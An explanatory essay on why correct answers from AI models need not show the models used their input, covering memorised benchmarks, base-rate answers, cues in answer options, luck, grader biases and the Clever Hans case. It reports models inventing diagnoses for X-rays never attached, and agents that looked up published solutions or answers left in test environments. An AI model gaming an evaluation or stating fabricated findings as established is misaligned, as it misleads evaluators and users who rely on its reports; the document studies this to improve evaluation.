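# Correct answers that a model's input could not support, and why expert graders miss them

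## What does a correct answer show about how a model used its input?

Researchers and companies test AI models with questions, many of which come with material to work from, such as an X-ray, a contract, a patient's history, or a folder of program code. An expert or an *LLM judge* (a language model that grades another model's answers) then compares the model's final answer with the right one. A test that scores only whether the final answer is correct is an *answer-checking evaluation*. A model can produce the right answer by reasoning from the material, but also from memory, from hints in the question, or by luck. A high score therefore does not necessarily mean that the model studied the material and reasoned from it, though people commonly assume it does.

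In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) told three models that one image was attached and asked for a description and a final diagnosis, but attached no image. In one version, the sender introduced himself as a 32-year-old Black man asking about his chest X-ray. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, in 77 of 100 runs, and none of those 77 replies mentioned that the X-ray was missing. The man is fictional, so he has no true diagnosis. But if a real patient with sarcoidosis sent the same message and his upload failed, he would get the correct diagnosis roughly three times in four. A doctor checking that diagnosis against the patient's records would mark it correct, though the model had never received the X-ray.

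*CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that the models in the experiment declined to diagnose in about 82% of about 11,700 responses and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%. Declining to answer, or saying that needed information is missing, is called *abstention*, and it was the right response here.

An evaluator who marks the sarcoidosis answer correct, and then credits the model with reading X-rays, assumes that the model would probably have got the answer wrong without the X-ray. The evaluator has checked the answer, but nobody has checked that assumption. Answer-checking evaluations rely on the same unstated premise, that the answer was hard to get any other way.

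It is often reasonable to assume that a person who answers correctly used the input. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mirage* that a person, who has not absorbed an enormous body of text, would naturally answer a question about an image by looking at it. A model has absorbed that text, and training rewards it for right answers regardless of how it reaches them. The assumption fails most plainly under *contamination*, when test questions or their answers are in the model's training data.

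### Correct, supported, used

Three properties of an answer are easily confused. An answer is *correct* if it matches the facts. The input *supports* an answer if the input and the background knowledge the evaluation permits are together enough to establish it. The model *used* the input if it got the answer from it. An *unsupported answer*, which may be correct or incorrect, is one that the model states as established although the input and the permitted knowledge do not establish it.

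An answer can be correct or incorrect, and the model's input may or may not support it, which gives four cases. In each case below, the question is what is wrong with the patient's lungs, and the model answers "collapsed lung".

| | The input supports the answer | The input does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The X-ray shows a collapsed lung, and the patient has one. | No X-ray arrived. The patient happens to have a collapsed lung. |
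| **Wrong** | The file holds another patient's X-ray, which shows a collapsed lung. This patient has pneumonia. | No X-ray arrived. The patient has pneumonia. |

An evaluation that only checks answers distinguishes the rows but not the columns. If the input is accurate, an answer that it establishes cannot be false, so answers fall in the bottom left cell only when something else has gone wrong, such as a mislabelled file, an outdated document or a faulty answer key. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which two people share a name. The document is about one of them and the answer key is about the other, so a model that reads the document properly is marked wrong.

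The count in the top right cell can be large. Joren and colleagues studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents, and found that leading models still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the documents did not contain enough information to answer the question. Some of those answers presumably came from general knowledge. Whether they count as unsupported depends on whether the evaluation allows general knowledge or requires answers to come from the documents alone.

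The table does not show the third property, and even its top left cell contains answers that did not depend on the input. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave a medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, X-rays with yes-or-no questions about them. The model said "Yes" every time it gave an answer. When the finding in question was present, "Yes" was correct and the X-ray supported it, so a radiologist comparing the answer with the X-ray would have had no reason to object. A model that always says "Yes" scores 100% on a set of questions where the finding is always present.

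Philosophers call a belief that is true by accident a case of *epistemic luck*, and they call the link between a belief and the reason someone actually holds it the *basing relation*. For example, a juror may hear conclusive evidence of guilt but vote to convict because she dislikes the defendant's face. Her verdict is correct and the evidence supports it, but she did not base it on the evidence. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that evaluators of AI systems should require a proper basing relation as well as coherent explanations that fit the facts.

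A model's *stated reasoning*, the explanation or chain of thought it writes with its answer, is weak evidence of how it used its input. Asadi and colleagues found that models given no image wrote descriptions that looked just like descriptions of real images. A more direct approach is to remove or replace part of the input. In a *blind run*, the model gets the question without the *deciding input*, the part needed to determine the answer. A *swapped-input test* replaces the deciding input so that a different answer becomes correct.

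### When the input determines the answer

Whether the input supports an answer is a fact about the input and the question, and an evaluator can work it out without any model. Call the visible input V and the permitted knowledge K. List every way of filling in the missing facts that is consistent with both V and K, and work out the correct answer under each. An answer is *derivable* if and only if it is the correct answer under every filling on the list. One filling with a different answer is enough to defeat it. (The list must have at least one entry. If the input contradicts itself, no filling is consistent with it, and the rule would otherwise let any answer through.)

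In a toy example, a table lists three applicants for a permit, which requires both a valid licence and a paid fee.

| Applicant | Valid licence | Fee paid |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | missing |
| Cara | no | yes |

The question is which applicant, if exactly one, meets both conditions. Ben's missing entry can only be "yes" or "no". If it is "no", the answer is Ada. If it is "yes", Ada and Ben both qualify, so the answer is no single applicant. "Ada" therefore can't be derived from the input. A model that replies "Ada" will be right if Ben turns out not to have paid, but the input still won't support its answer.

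A gap in the input matters only if filling it differently would change the answer. In the example, "Does Ada meet both conditions?" has a derivable answer because it doesn't depend on Ben's missing fee entry. The original question would also have a derivable answer if Ben's entry were "no" and Cara's were missing instead. Cara has no licence, so she would fail whatever her fee entry was, and the answer would have to be "Ada".

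Whether an input supports an answer also depends on what other knowledge the evaluation permits. In the first example, if the model may also rely on an official notice that exactly one applicant qualified, the notice rules out the possibility that Ben has paid. The model can then derive "Ada", even though the table hasn't changed. If an evaluation doesn't specify what knowledge it permits, it is unclear whether the input supports the answer.

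Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, uses a program to apply the same rule to small tables with one missing field. The program can flag an unsupported answer without consulting the hidden value. Ordinary documents have no short list of values to try, so someone has to judge whether they contain enough information to support an answer. A *sufficiency label* is such a judgement, made without looking at the model's answer.

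### When the input only makes an answer more probable

The strict definition suits tables and logic puzzles, but much real evidence does not meet it. Joren and colleagues give the example of a text that says Ali lives in Paris, with a question about which country he lives in. The text is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. They count it as sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, since it is then "almost certain" that he lives in France. The longer text still fails the strict definition, because a Texan on holiday could have taken the same train.

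For such cases, the evaluator can replace "under every filling" with a probability. The evaluator weights each filling by how likely it is given V and K, adds up the weights of the fillings in which the answer is correct, and counts the answer as supported if the total passes a threshold fixed in advance. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The model's wording also matters, because an input that supports "probably France" may not support "France".

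In the sarcoidosis case, the patient's age, sex and race are medical evidence, and Vohra notes that sarcoidosis is more common among Black adults in the United States. He also says that his experiment cannot distinguish a model that has learned accurate disease rates from one that has absorbed a bias from its training text. Either way, the description is far too little for a diagnosis. Sapio cites a Cleveland Clinic figure of fewer than 200,000 cases in the United States at any one time, which is less than one person in 1,700. Even if belonging to a particular group multiplied that risk by ten, it would be below 1%. People who get chest X-rays are more likely to be ill than the general public, so the true figure for them is higher, but the message could support little more than "sarcoidosis is worth considering".

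### How much a correct answer proves

The hidden premise is about *blind accuracy*, the share of questions that the model answers correctly in a blind run. We can use that share in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to measure how strongly a correct answer suggests that the model used its input.

All the figures in this example are invented. Before seeing the answer, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the model used the input and that it did not. If it used the input, it answers correctly 90% of the time. If it did not, it answers correctly at its blind accuracy, b. Then:

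P(used the input | correct) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × b)

If b is 70% and 100 of 200 answers used the input, then 90 of those 100 are correct, as are 70 of the other 100. Of the 160 correct answers, 90 used the input, which is 56%. The evaluator started at 50%, so they have learned almost nothing from seeing a correct answer. If b is 20%, only 20 of the answers that didn't use the input are correct, and the share is 90 out of 110, or 82%.

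At b = 90%, a correct answer would be no evidence that the model had used the input, and above that it would count slightly against it. A correct answer is strong evidence when the question is nearly impossible to guess. Asadi and colleagues asked one model for the number on a licence plate in a photograph they had not supplied, and it invented a Texas plate, "BYR 3342". The chance of inventing the true number is tiny, so a model that reports the right plate has almost certainly read it, unless the photograph and its number were in the training data. A correct answer to a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence, because random guessing gets about half of them right.

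Measured blind accuracies cover much of this range. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from medical questions. GPT-5 still correctly answered 82.9% of a set from the journal JAMA, compared with 37.7% of 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians had picked out as needing the image. Using these accuracies in the formula, with the same invented 90% and even starting odds, a correct answer raises the probability from 50% to 52% on the first set and to 70% on the second.

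Over hundreds of questions, lucky guesses average out to a steady blind accuracy, which still contributes to the score. A model might score 80% overall and, as before, get 90% right whenever it uses the input. If it gets 70% right when it does not, it must have used the input on half the questions. If it gets 20% right, it used the input on about six questions in seven. The score is the same in both cases, so an evaluator cannot tell them apart without some estimate of blind accuracy.

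Even a measured blind accuracy is only a proxy for the number the formula needs, which is how often the model is right when it has the input and ignores it. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions without their images, well below the 20% expected from random choice, because it mostly refused to answer. Refusing was sensible, but an evaluator can learn little from it about what the model would do if it were given an image and failed to read it. Conversely, a high blind accuracy does not show that the model ignored its input, because a model that can name the disease without the X-ray may still read the X-ray when it has one.

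## Where does a correct answer come from when the input could not supply it?

A model can answer correctly without the deciding input in five main ways. It may remember the question from training, give an answer that is usually right, pick up hints from the wording or the answer options, find the answer somewhere in the test environment, or get lucky. Several of these can contribute to the same answer, and blind accuracy does not show which ones did. The difference matters to anyone fixing a test, because writing new questions removes some of them but not others.

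### Memory of the test

The internet text that models learn from includes many published tests and their solutions. A model trained on a question often enough can continue it from the opening words. Researchers can check for this by giving the model only the start of a question and seeing what it writes next.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 maths problems, and let them continue the text. They counted how often each model restored the missing text exactly and how often it correctly answered the full problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba, restored the text in 54.6% of cases and answered correctly in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

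In one example, the researchers cut a problem off after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". That question could end in many ways, with different answers. A general-purpose Qwen model completed it with the original wording, which asks when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. The answer is 7 because 2^24 is a perfect nth power whenever n divides 24, and 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. Llama completed it as a different question. The Qwen model also wrote a sensible derivation, so a grader reading its solution would have found nothing wrong.

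Skill at maths can't explain this, because it can't reveal the missing part of a question. The effect also disappeared on newer problems. On a May 2025 version of the LiveMathBench benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored 0.0% of the problems and answered 2.0%, about the same as Llama. On the AIME, an American maths competition, it restored 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones. But a test can be public without the model having memorised it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored only one of 272 problems from MinervaMath, an older public set.

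Contamination had already misled other researchers. Several groups had raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by rewarding its answers at random during training, which should teach a model nothing about maths. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, rewarding correct answers reliably improved the model's performance, but random rewards did not. They concluded that the random rewards had mostly made it easier for the model to retrieve answers it had memorised.

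The truncation test can overstate memorization, because many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can supply without having seen the problem. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) tried the test on seven models with 60 recent AIME problems. When the models saw the first 80% of a problem, they restored the rest exactly in 8.6% of cases. Some of them might have seen the 2025 problems, but the figure was still 6.2% on the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models. When they saw only 40% or 60%, they never restored the rest exactly, so the 54.6% is still evidence of memory.

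Some of the correct answers in the 53.6% may be real solutions, because a truncated problem can still contain everything needed to solve it. Anand found that 36% of MATH-500 problems lose at most eight words when cut at the 60% mark, and sometimes the missing words only say how to write the answer. But when Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B only 40% of each problem, it still answered 41.2% correctly, and few problems can be solvable from so little.

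A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Anand also tested a model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further. It restored only 2.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 54.6% for the original model. The extra training may have removed the ability to recite the problems while leaving some of the benefit of having seen them, though Anand does not claim to have proved this. The same caution applies to *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images. Its developers gave three leading models the images and the first 35% of the questions, and found no strong evidence that the models had memorised the rest. Naming the exam and year did not clearly help the models either.

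A model can also remember part of a test without its score depending on that memory. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed fourteen models only the answer options from medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, although distinctive options might let a model work out the question without having seen it. Their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memory of particular questions seems unlikely to explain most of their score.

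### The SWE-bench Verified audit

When a model answers a programming test from memory, its answer can include a detail that was missing from the task. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check the model's changes.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from a larger benchmark. Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them reported a serious flaw. OpenAI also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

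In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the set. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

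- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests insisted on a particular implementation and rejected other working solutions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

These percentages apply only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, not to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 362 tasks it did not cover may also contain flaws, but probably at a lower rate, since a test that rejects working solutions tends to make a task hard to pass.

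The flawed tasks were useful for detecting when a model answered from memory. If the hidden tests require a name that appears nowhere in the description or the code, a model working only from its input has little chance of passing. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a popular framework for building websites. The tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django 4.1 did introduce it. A developer working on the problem at the time could not have read this in the release notes, however well they knew Django, because 4.1 had not been released yet.

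A model might pass such a task by guessing an obvious name rather than remembering it, as OpenAI concedes about a similar task. OpenAI therefore also tested for memory directly, by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification code.

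OpenAI does not say how many tasks the models remembered, but *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers an estimate. Human experts showed a model each problem description piece by piece, without any code, and looked in its answers for correct details they had not yet revealed. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks. This figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which it might have worked out from knowing the project. For more than 18% of tasks, the models recalled the contents of the fix or the tests, which is much harder to do without having seen them. Disguising familiar names and layouts also lowered scores on these tasks, but not on tasks newer than the models.

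### Answers that are usually right

If one answer is correct more often than the others, a model can score well by always giving it. Its score is then the share of questions with that answer. The model from the previous section that answered "Yes" to every question about chest X-rays is an extreme case.

The same thing can happen when the answer is a number that seems impossible to guess. In October 2026, researchers published a set of puzzles about pictures of 3D objects made of coloured blocks. When they removed the pictures, three models answered 0 to every question in one task and scored 51%. In another task, which asked how many floors of an object were visible, the models answered 3 every time and scored 43%. Someone who saw only the 43% might reasonably think the models had used some visual information.

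An evaluator can guard against this mistake by working out what score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. In another of the puzzle tasks, that score was 77%, so the best model's 90% was only 13 points better.

A model that always gives the most common answer is easy to detect by calculating accuracy separately for each correct answer, because it gets every question with that answer right and every other question wrong. A subtler model might give whichever diagnosis is most common for patients of the same age or with the same symptoms. Doctors rightly use such base rates too, but they combine them with what they see on the scan. A model that relies on base rates alone will tend to miss patients whose disease is unusual for people like them, and these misses will barely lower its score on a test with few such patients.

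### Cues in the question and its answer options

The wording of multiple-choice options can reveal the correct answer. Suppose the options are "acute bacterial meningitis", "acute viral meningitis", "chronic bacterial meningitis" and "acute bacterial encephalitis". The first differs from each of the others by one word, while the others differ from one another by two. A question writer who makes each wrong option by changing one word of the correct answer produces this pattern, and a test-taker who notices it can choose the first option without knowing any medicine or anything about the patient.

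Gu and colleagues tested how much models gain from the answer options. In their 175 image-dependent questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which have five options each, they replaced the wrong options, one after another, with options from unrelated questions. GPT-5's accuracy changed as follows.

| Wrong options replaced | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
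| 1 | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 90.9% |

When GPT-5 had the image, replacing the wrong options made the questions easier, because the new ones had nothing to do with the picture and GPT-5 could rule them out. Without the image, the replacement lowered its accuracy to the level of random guessing. The question and the correct option stayed the same, so GPT-5's earlier above-chance accuracy without the image must have depended on the original wrong options.

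GPT-5 may have used patterns among the options, like the one in the meningitis example, or it may have remembered the questions and recognised them by their options. Many of the questions are little more than "What is the diagnosis?", so they differ almost entirely in their options. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that strong models can sometimes reconstruct a question from its options, which makes the second explanation more credible. The replacement test cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because new options would disrupt both the patterns and the recognition.

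In another version, Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", which was the honest choice without the image. Yet the accuracy of four of the five models rose, with GPT-5 going from 37.7% to 42.9%. The models seem to have ruled out "Unknown", which left them fewer options to choose from.

In the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, average accuracy on medical questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the answer options were removed and the models had to write their own answers. Giveaways in the options explain at most part of this drop, because recognising a correct answer is easier than recalling it, for people as well as models, and a model without options also makes fewer lucky guesses.

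Cues can also run through a whole benchmark, in patterns that no one would notice from reading individual questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small, text-only language model to find such patterns. It had 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. They trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with all the X-rays removed. On questions that the benchmark's creators had kept private, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

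The small model had no X-rays, and it is very unlikely to have memorised the private questions. It must have learned patterns in this benchmark's questions, including which answers usually accompany which kinds of wording. It probably also learned some base rates, and the experiment does not separate their effect from that of cues in the wording.

The result shows that a model can outscore radiologists on ReXVQA without being able to read an X-ray, so beating them on this benchmark does not by itself show that a model is good at reading X-rays. The comparison with radiologists was not equal, because the model had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source. The result also does not show that the leading models rely on the same patterns.

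### Answers in the test environment

Many newer evaluations test *agents*, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent that can look up an answer during the test doesn't need to remember it. Hamin and Edelman call this *solution contamination* in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. They work at a centre for AI testing within NIST, the US standards agency, and searched the centre's records of past evaluations for examples.

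Some agents found published solutions to hacking puzzles on the internet. Others, asked to fix a bug, looked at a later version of the software where the bug was already fixed. The test environment can also contain the answer. In one case described in NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*, the evaluators had accidentally left a solution in a configuration file.

An answer found this way is supported by something the model read, but the evaluator did not mean to provide that material, and someone doing the same job in real life would not have it. The model may not have broken any explicit rule. NIST's *Background* argues that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intention, regardless of what the model understood about the rules.

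Agents succeeded by looking up the answer in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and at least 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified. The true rates may be higher, because the search could have missed cases. The problem can be much larger elsewhere. NIST cites a finding by the company Scale AI that models' performance dropped by about 15% when the company blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks. How often agents look up answers depends on what they can reach and how easy the answers are to find.

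Looking up an answer leaves a record, unlike recalling one from memory. The log of an agent's actions shows which pages and files it opened, so an evaluator can see where it found the answer. The NIST team used a language model to search the logs, and people then checked each successful case it found.

### Luck

A random guess among k options is right with probability 1/k, so guessing on n questions gives n/k correct answers on average. The standard deviation, or typical distance from that average, is √(n × 1/k × (1 − 1/k)). For the 175 five-option questions, the average is 35 correct answers and the standard deviation is 5.3. Without the images, GPT-5 got 66 right, almost six standard deviations above 35, so luck cannot explain the whole result.

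It could still explain many of the individual answers. Suppose that GPT-5 had some way of identifying the correct option for a fraction q of the questions and guessed at random on the rest. Its expected accuracy would be:

q + (1 − q)/5

This equals 37.7% when q is about 22%. On these assumptions, GPT-5 identified the answer to about 39 questions and guessed on the other 136, getting about 27 of them right. About two in five of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. In practice, not every question falls into one of these two groups. A model that can rule out three of the five options, for instance, has a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

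Repeated attempts make a lucky correct answer more likely. If an evaluator counts a question with k options as solved when any of n independent guesses is right, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − 1/k)^n. With four options and five guesses, that is 76%. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, criticise studies that give a newly trained model more attempts than the older model they compare it with.

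Luck matters much less when a model has to produce the answer itself, though it doesn't disappear. Wu and colleagues found that Llama got one AIME 2025 problem right through faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random on all 30 problems would have about a 3% chance of getting at least one right. The chance of guessing a long secret code is practically zero. NIST found that agents often tried to guess the codes that solve Cybench puzzles and never succeeded.

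A model can get a question right by luck only if it answers, and some kinds of training make models answer more often. Tu and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version given extra training in reasoning. On a set of factual questions, the number left unanswered fell from 1,136 to 102, while accuracy on the questions both versions answered fell slightly, from 12.5% to 10.5%. If one in ten of the 1,034 additional answers were right, the model would gain about 103 correct answers and 931 wrong ones. A score that counts only correct answers would rise without any gain in the model's knowledge.

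An evaluator can't tell from a single correct answer whether the model guessed. If the evaluator shuffles the options and asks again several times, a model that was guessing will get some of the questions wrong, while one that remembers the answers or can work them out will mostly keep getting them right.

### Which of these persist on fresh private questions

Using new, private questions largely prevents a model from answering from memory of the test, as the Qwen model's collapse on LiveMathBench suggests. But a new question can still resemble an older one. Anand notes that researchers found problems similar to several from AIME 2025 that were online before the contest. A model that had learned those would have had an advantage.

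Keeping questions private also stops agents from finding published solutions on the internet, at least until someone leaks the questions. It does not stop them from finding an answer left in the test environment by mistake. NIST points out that an agent can find an answer during a test even when the model could not have memorized it because the benchmark is newer than the model.

A random guesser has a 20% chance of answering a five-option question correctly, even if the question is new. Only a change of format, such as asking for a written answer, reduces that chance.

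Base rates and cues usually persist as well, because they come from how people choose cases and write questions. If a hospital adds new cases to a private test, the common diseases will probably still be common, and the same question writers will probably keep their habits. New writers might remove the old cues but could easily introduce others. The private ReXVQA questions came from the same source as the public ones, and a model with no access to the X-rays still outscored radiologists on them.

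## Why do expert graders accept unsupported answers?

Expert graders can accept unsupported answers even though many of them read the model's explanation too, and some evaluators ask them whether the input was enough to support the answer.

Experts tend to check an answer against their own knowledge, fill in missing information without noticing, and think better of reasoning that ends in the right answer. They also often see different material than the model was given, and checking whether the input supports an answer takes much longer than checking whether the answer looks right. Researchers have measured some of these problems in people who grade AI answers, but the evidence for others comes mostly from psychology.

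### Clever Hans

In 1904, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans became famous for answering questions by tapping his hoof. He seemed able to add, spell, recognise musical notes and work out the day of the week for a given date. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had taught him with aids meant for young children. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, so a secret signal from his owner seemed unlikely.

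That September, a commission of thirteen men, including the psychologist Carl Stumpf and a circus manager, reported that they had found no tricks. Stumpf explains in his introduction to Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) that the commission had asked only whether the questioners were helping Hans on purpose. It took no position on whether Hans could think and recommended further research. Many people still took the report as confirmation that he could think.

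Oskar Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, then compared questions that the questioner could answer with questions that the questioner could not.

| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

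For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both. In a separate test, Hans named the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, but his keeper was present and knew those four. When Pfungst chose more distant dates, "both man and beast were hopelessly lost".

These tests showed that Hans needed someone nearby who knew the answer, but not how he got the answer from them. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not, so the signal had to be visible. Pfungst found it by watching von Osten, who leaned slightly forward after asking a question. Hans then began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten unintentionally jerked his head up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Other questioners made the same movements.

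The commission could tell that Hans's answers were right, and its members watched closely for signals, but nobody had yet tested him systematically on questions that no one present could answer. Watching more closely would probably not have helped, since Stumpf reports that later spectators could not see the movement even when they knew which one to look for. Pfungst succeeded by removing the improper source of the answers while keeping the question. A blind run instead removes the proper source and leaves the improper ones.

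### Experts check the answer against what they know

The quickest way to grade a diagnosis is to compare it with the right one, which the expert either knows or reads from an answer key. This works well for checking correctness, but to check whether the model's input supports the diagnosis, the expert has to set the right answer aside and ask what that input establishes by itself.

People can miss a lack of support even when support is the only thing they have to judge. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and cite their sources. Human judges read an answer one sentence at a time, together with the first passage each sentence cited, and decided whether the passage supported the sentence fully, partly or not at all. The organisers reviewed some of these judgements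 and found cases where a judge had chosen "full support" although the passage gave none. They suspect that the judges were relying on their own memory or understanding of the topic.

This explanation is plausible but still a suspicion, because the organisers did not compare judges who knew a topic with judges who did not. They say only that such errors happened occasionally. They also found the opposite error, in which judges missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage and chose "no support". Careless reading can therefore also make a grader too strict.

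### Experts fill gaps in the input

Every text leaves things out, and readers fill them in from general knowledge, usually without noticing. Experts can fill in more than other readers, so an incomplete input can look complete to an expert.

In the earlier permit example, a clerk who remembers that Ben never paid his fee might think the answer "Ada" is obvious from the table, but a model that has only the table cannot derive it.

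*HAGRID* (Kamalloo, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) may contain a published example of the same thing. Annotators judged whether Wikipedia passages supported the answers that GPT-3.5 had written from them. When asked for Octavia E. Butler's first novel, the model answered *Patternmaster*, and the annotators marked the answer as supported. The cited passage, as printed, says that Butler began working on a series of novels in 1974 and that the first was *Patternmaster*. She could have published another novel before the series. Someone who already knows that *Patternmaster* was her first novel could easily overlook this gap. Kamalloo and colleagues shortened the passage for print, so the full version may show whether it supports the answer.

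The argument for this mechanism relies mainly on how people read in general. One example is not enough to establish how often experts fill in gaps when they grade AI answers.

### Knowing the outcome

People tend to judge a decision more favourably when they know it turned out well, even if that was luck. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. For example, people may think better of a surgeon's decision to attempt a risky operation if they hear that the patient survived. A grader who knows that a model's answer is right may be similarly generous to its reasoning. This is an inference from how people judge other people's decisions. The evidence from AI grading is consistent with it but doesn't prove it.

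The most detailed evidence comes from *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of engineering problems. Five models each answered 60 problems. For every response, three experts in the relevant branch of engineering labelled the final answer, each step, and the overall soundness of the reasoning.

Gull and colleagues measured how well the experts agreed using *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

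kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each accept 90% of answers. If they decided independently, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree 91% of the time, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

The engineers' kappa was 0.966 for final answers and a lower but still good 0.781 for steps. Experts evidently find it harder to judge how a model reached an answer than to judge the answer itself. Some of the disagreement came from individual experts being inconsistent. When they relabelled a few responses without seeing their earlier labels, their agreement with themselves was only 0.828.

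Reporting only the 0.966 agreement on final answers would give a misleading picture of how reliably experts judge reasoning. Even perfect agreement would not show that the model's input supported those answers, because three experts can all recognise a correct answer without checking where it came from.

The experts' verdicts on soundness closely followed the final answer. Responses they called sound were more likely to have the correct answer than those they called unsound. Gull and colleagues measured this relationship with a statistic called AUROC and got 0.974. AUROC is 0.5 when the answer's correctness doesn't help predict the verdict and 1 when it predicts the verdict perfectly.

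Outcome bias would produce this pattern, but so would fair grading, since sound reasoning usually leads to correct answers. The experts did catch errors in responses whose final answers were correct, marking 178 steps as wrong. Of these, 175 were calculation slips, which an expert could reasonably forgive when judging the reasoning as a whole. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show different experts the same reasoning and tell only some of them that the answer was right.

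Graders can also see another judge's verdict before they reach their own. In the TREC competition, human judges assessed the answers on 22 topics from scratch. On another 14 topics, they first saw the verdict of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They agreed with GPT-4o in 56% of cases when they judged from scratch and in 72.1% when they saw its verdict first.

Some of this rise could come from the second set being easier, because its topics were different. But the two sets seem fairly similar, since GPT-4o chose "full support" for 46% of the first and 49% of the second, and "no support" for 18% and 19%. So the human judges were probably influenced by the verdicts they saw. A model's verdict can help a tired judge notice a sentence they missed, but it can also lead them to accept support that is not there.

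An independent person reassessed 537 cases in which the original judge and GPT-4o had disagreed, and sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original judge. In the cases that people had judged from scratch, that person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31% of the time. GPT-4o's verdicts were therefore often worth considering. But when people agree with a model after seeing its verdict, their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right, because they did not judge independently.

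### Graders often see a different input

A doctor who checks a model's diagnosis usually has the patient's full record, including any X-ray that the model didn't receive. Even a careful doctor could therefore confirm that the X-ray supports the diagnosis without realizing that the model never had it.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) measured a similar mismatch in *AttributionBench*. They combined seven datasets in which people had judged whether evidence supported a claim, and tested whether models gave the same verdicts. They then examined more than 300 cases in which GPT-3.5 had disagreed with the human label, and traced about 26.8% of them to people having seen a whole web page while GPT-3.5 received only an extract.

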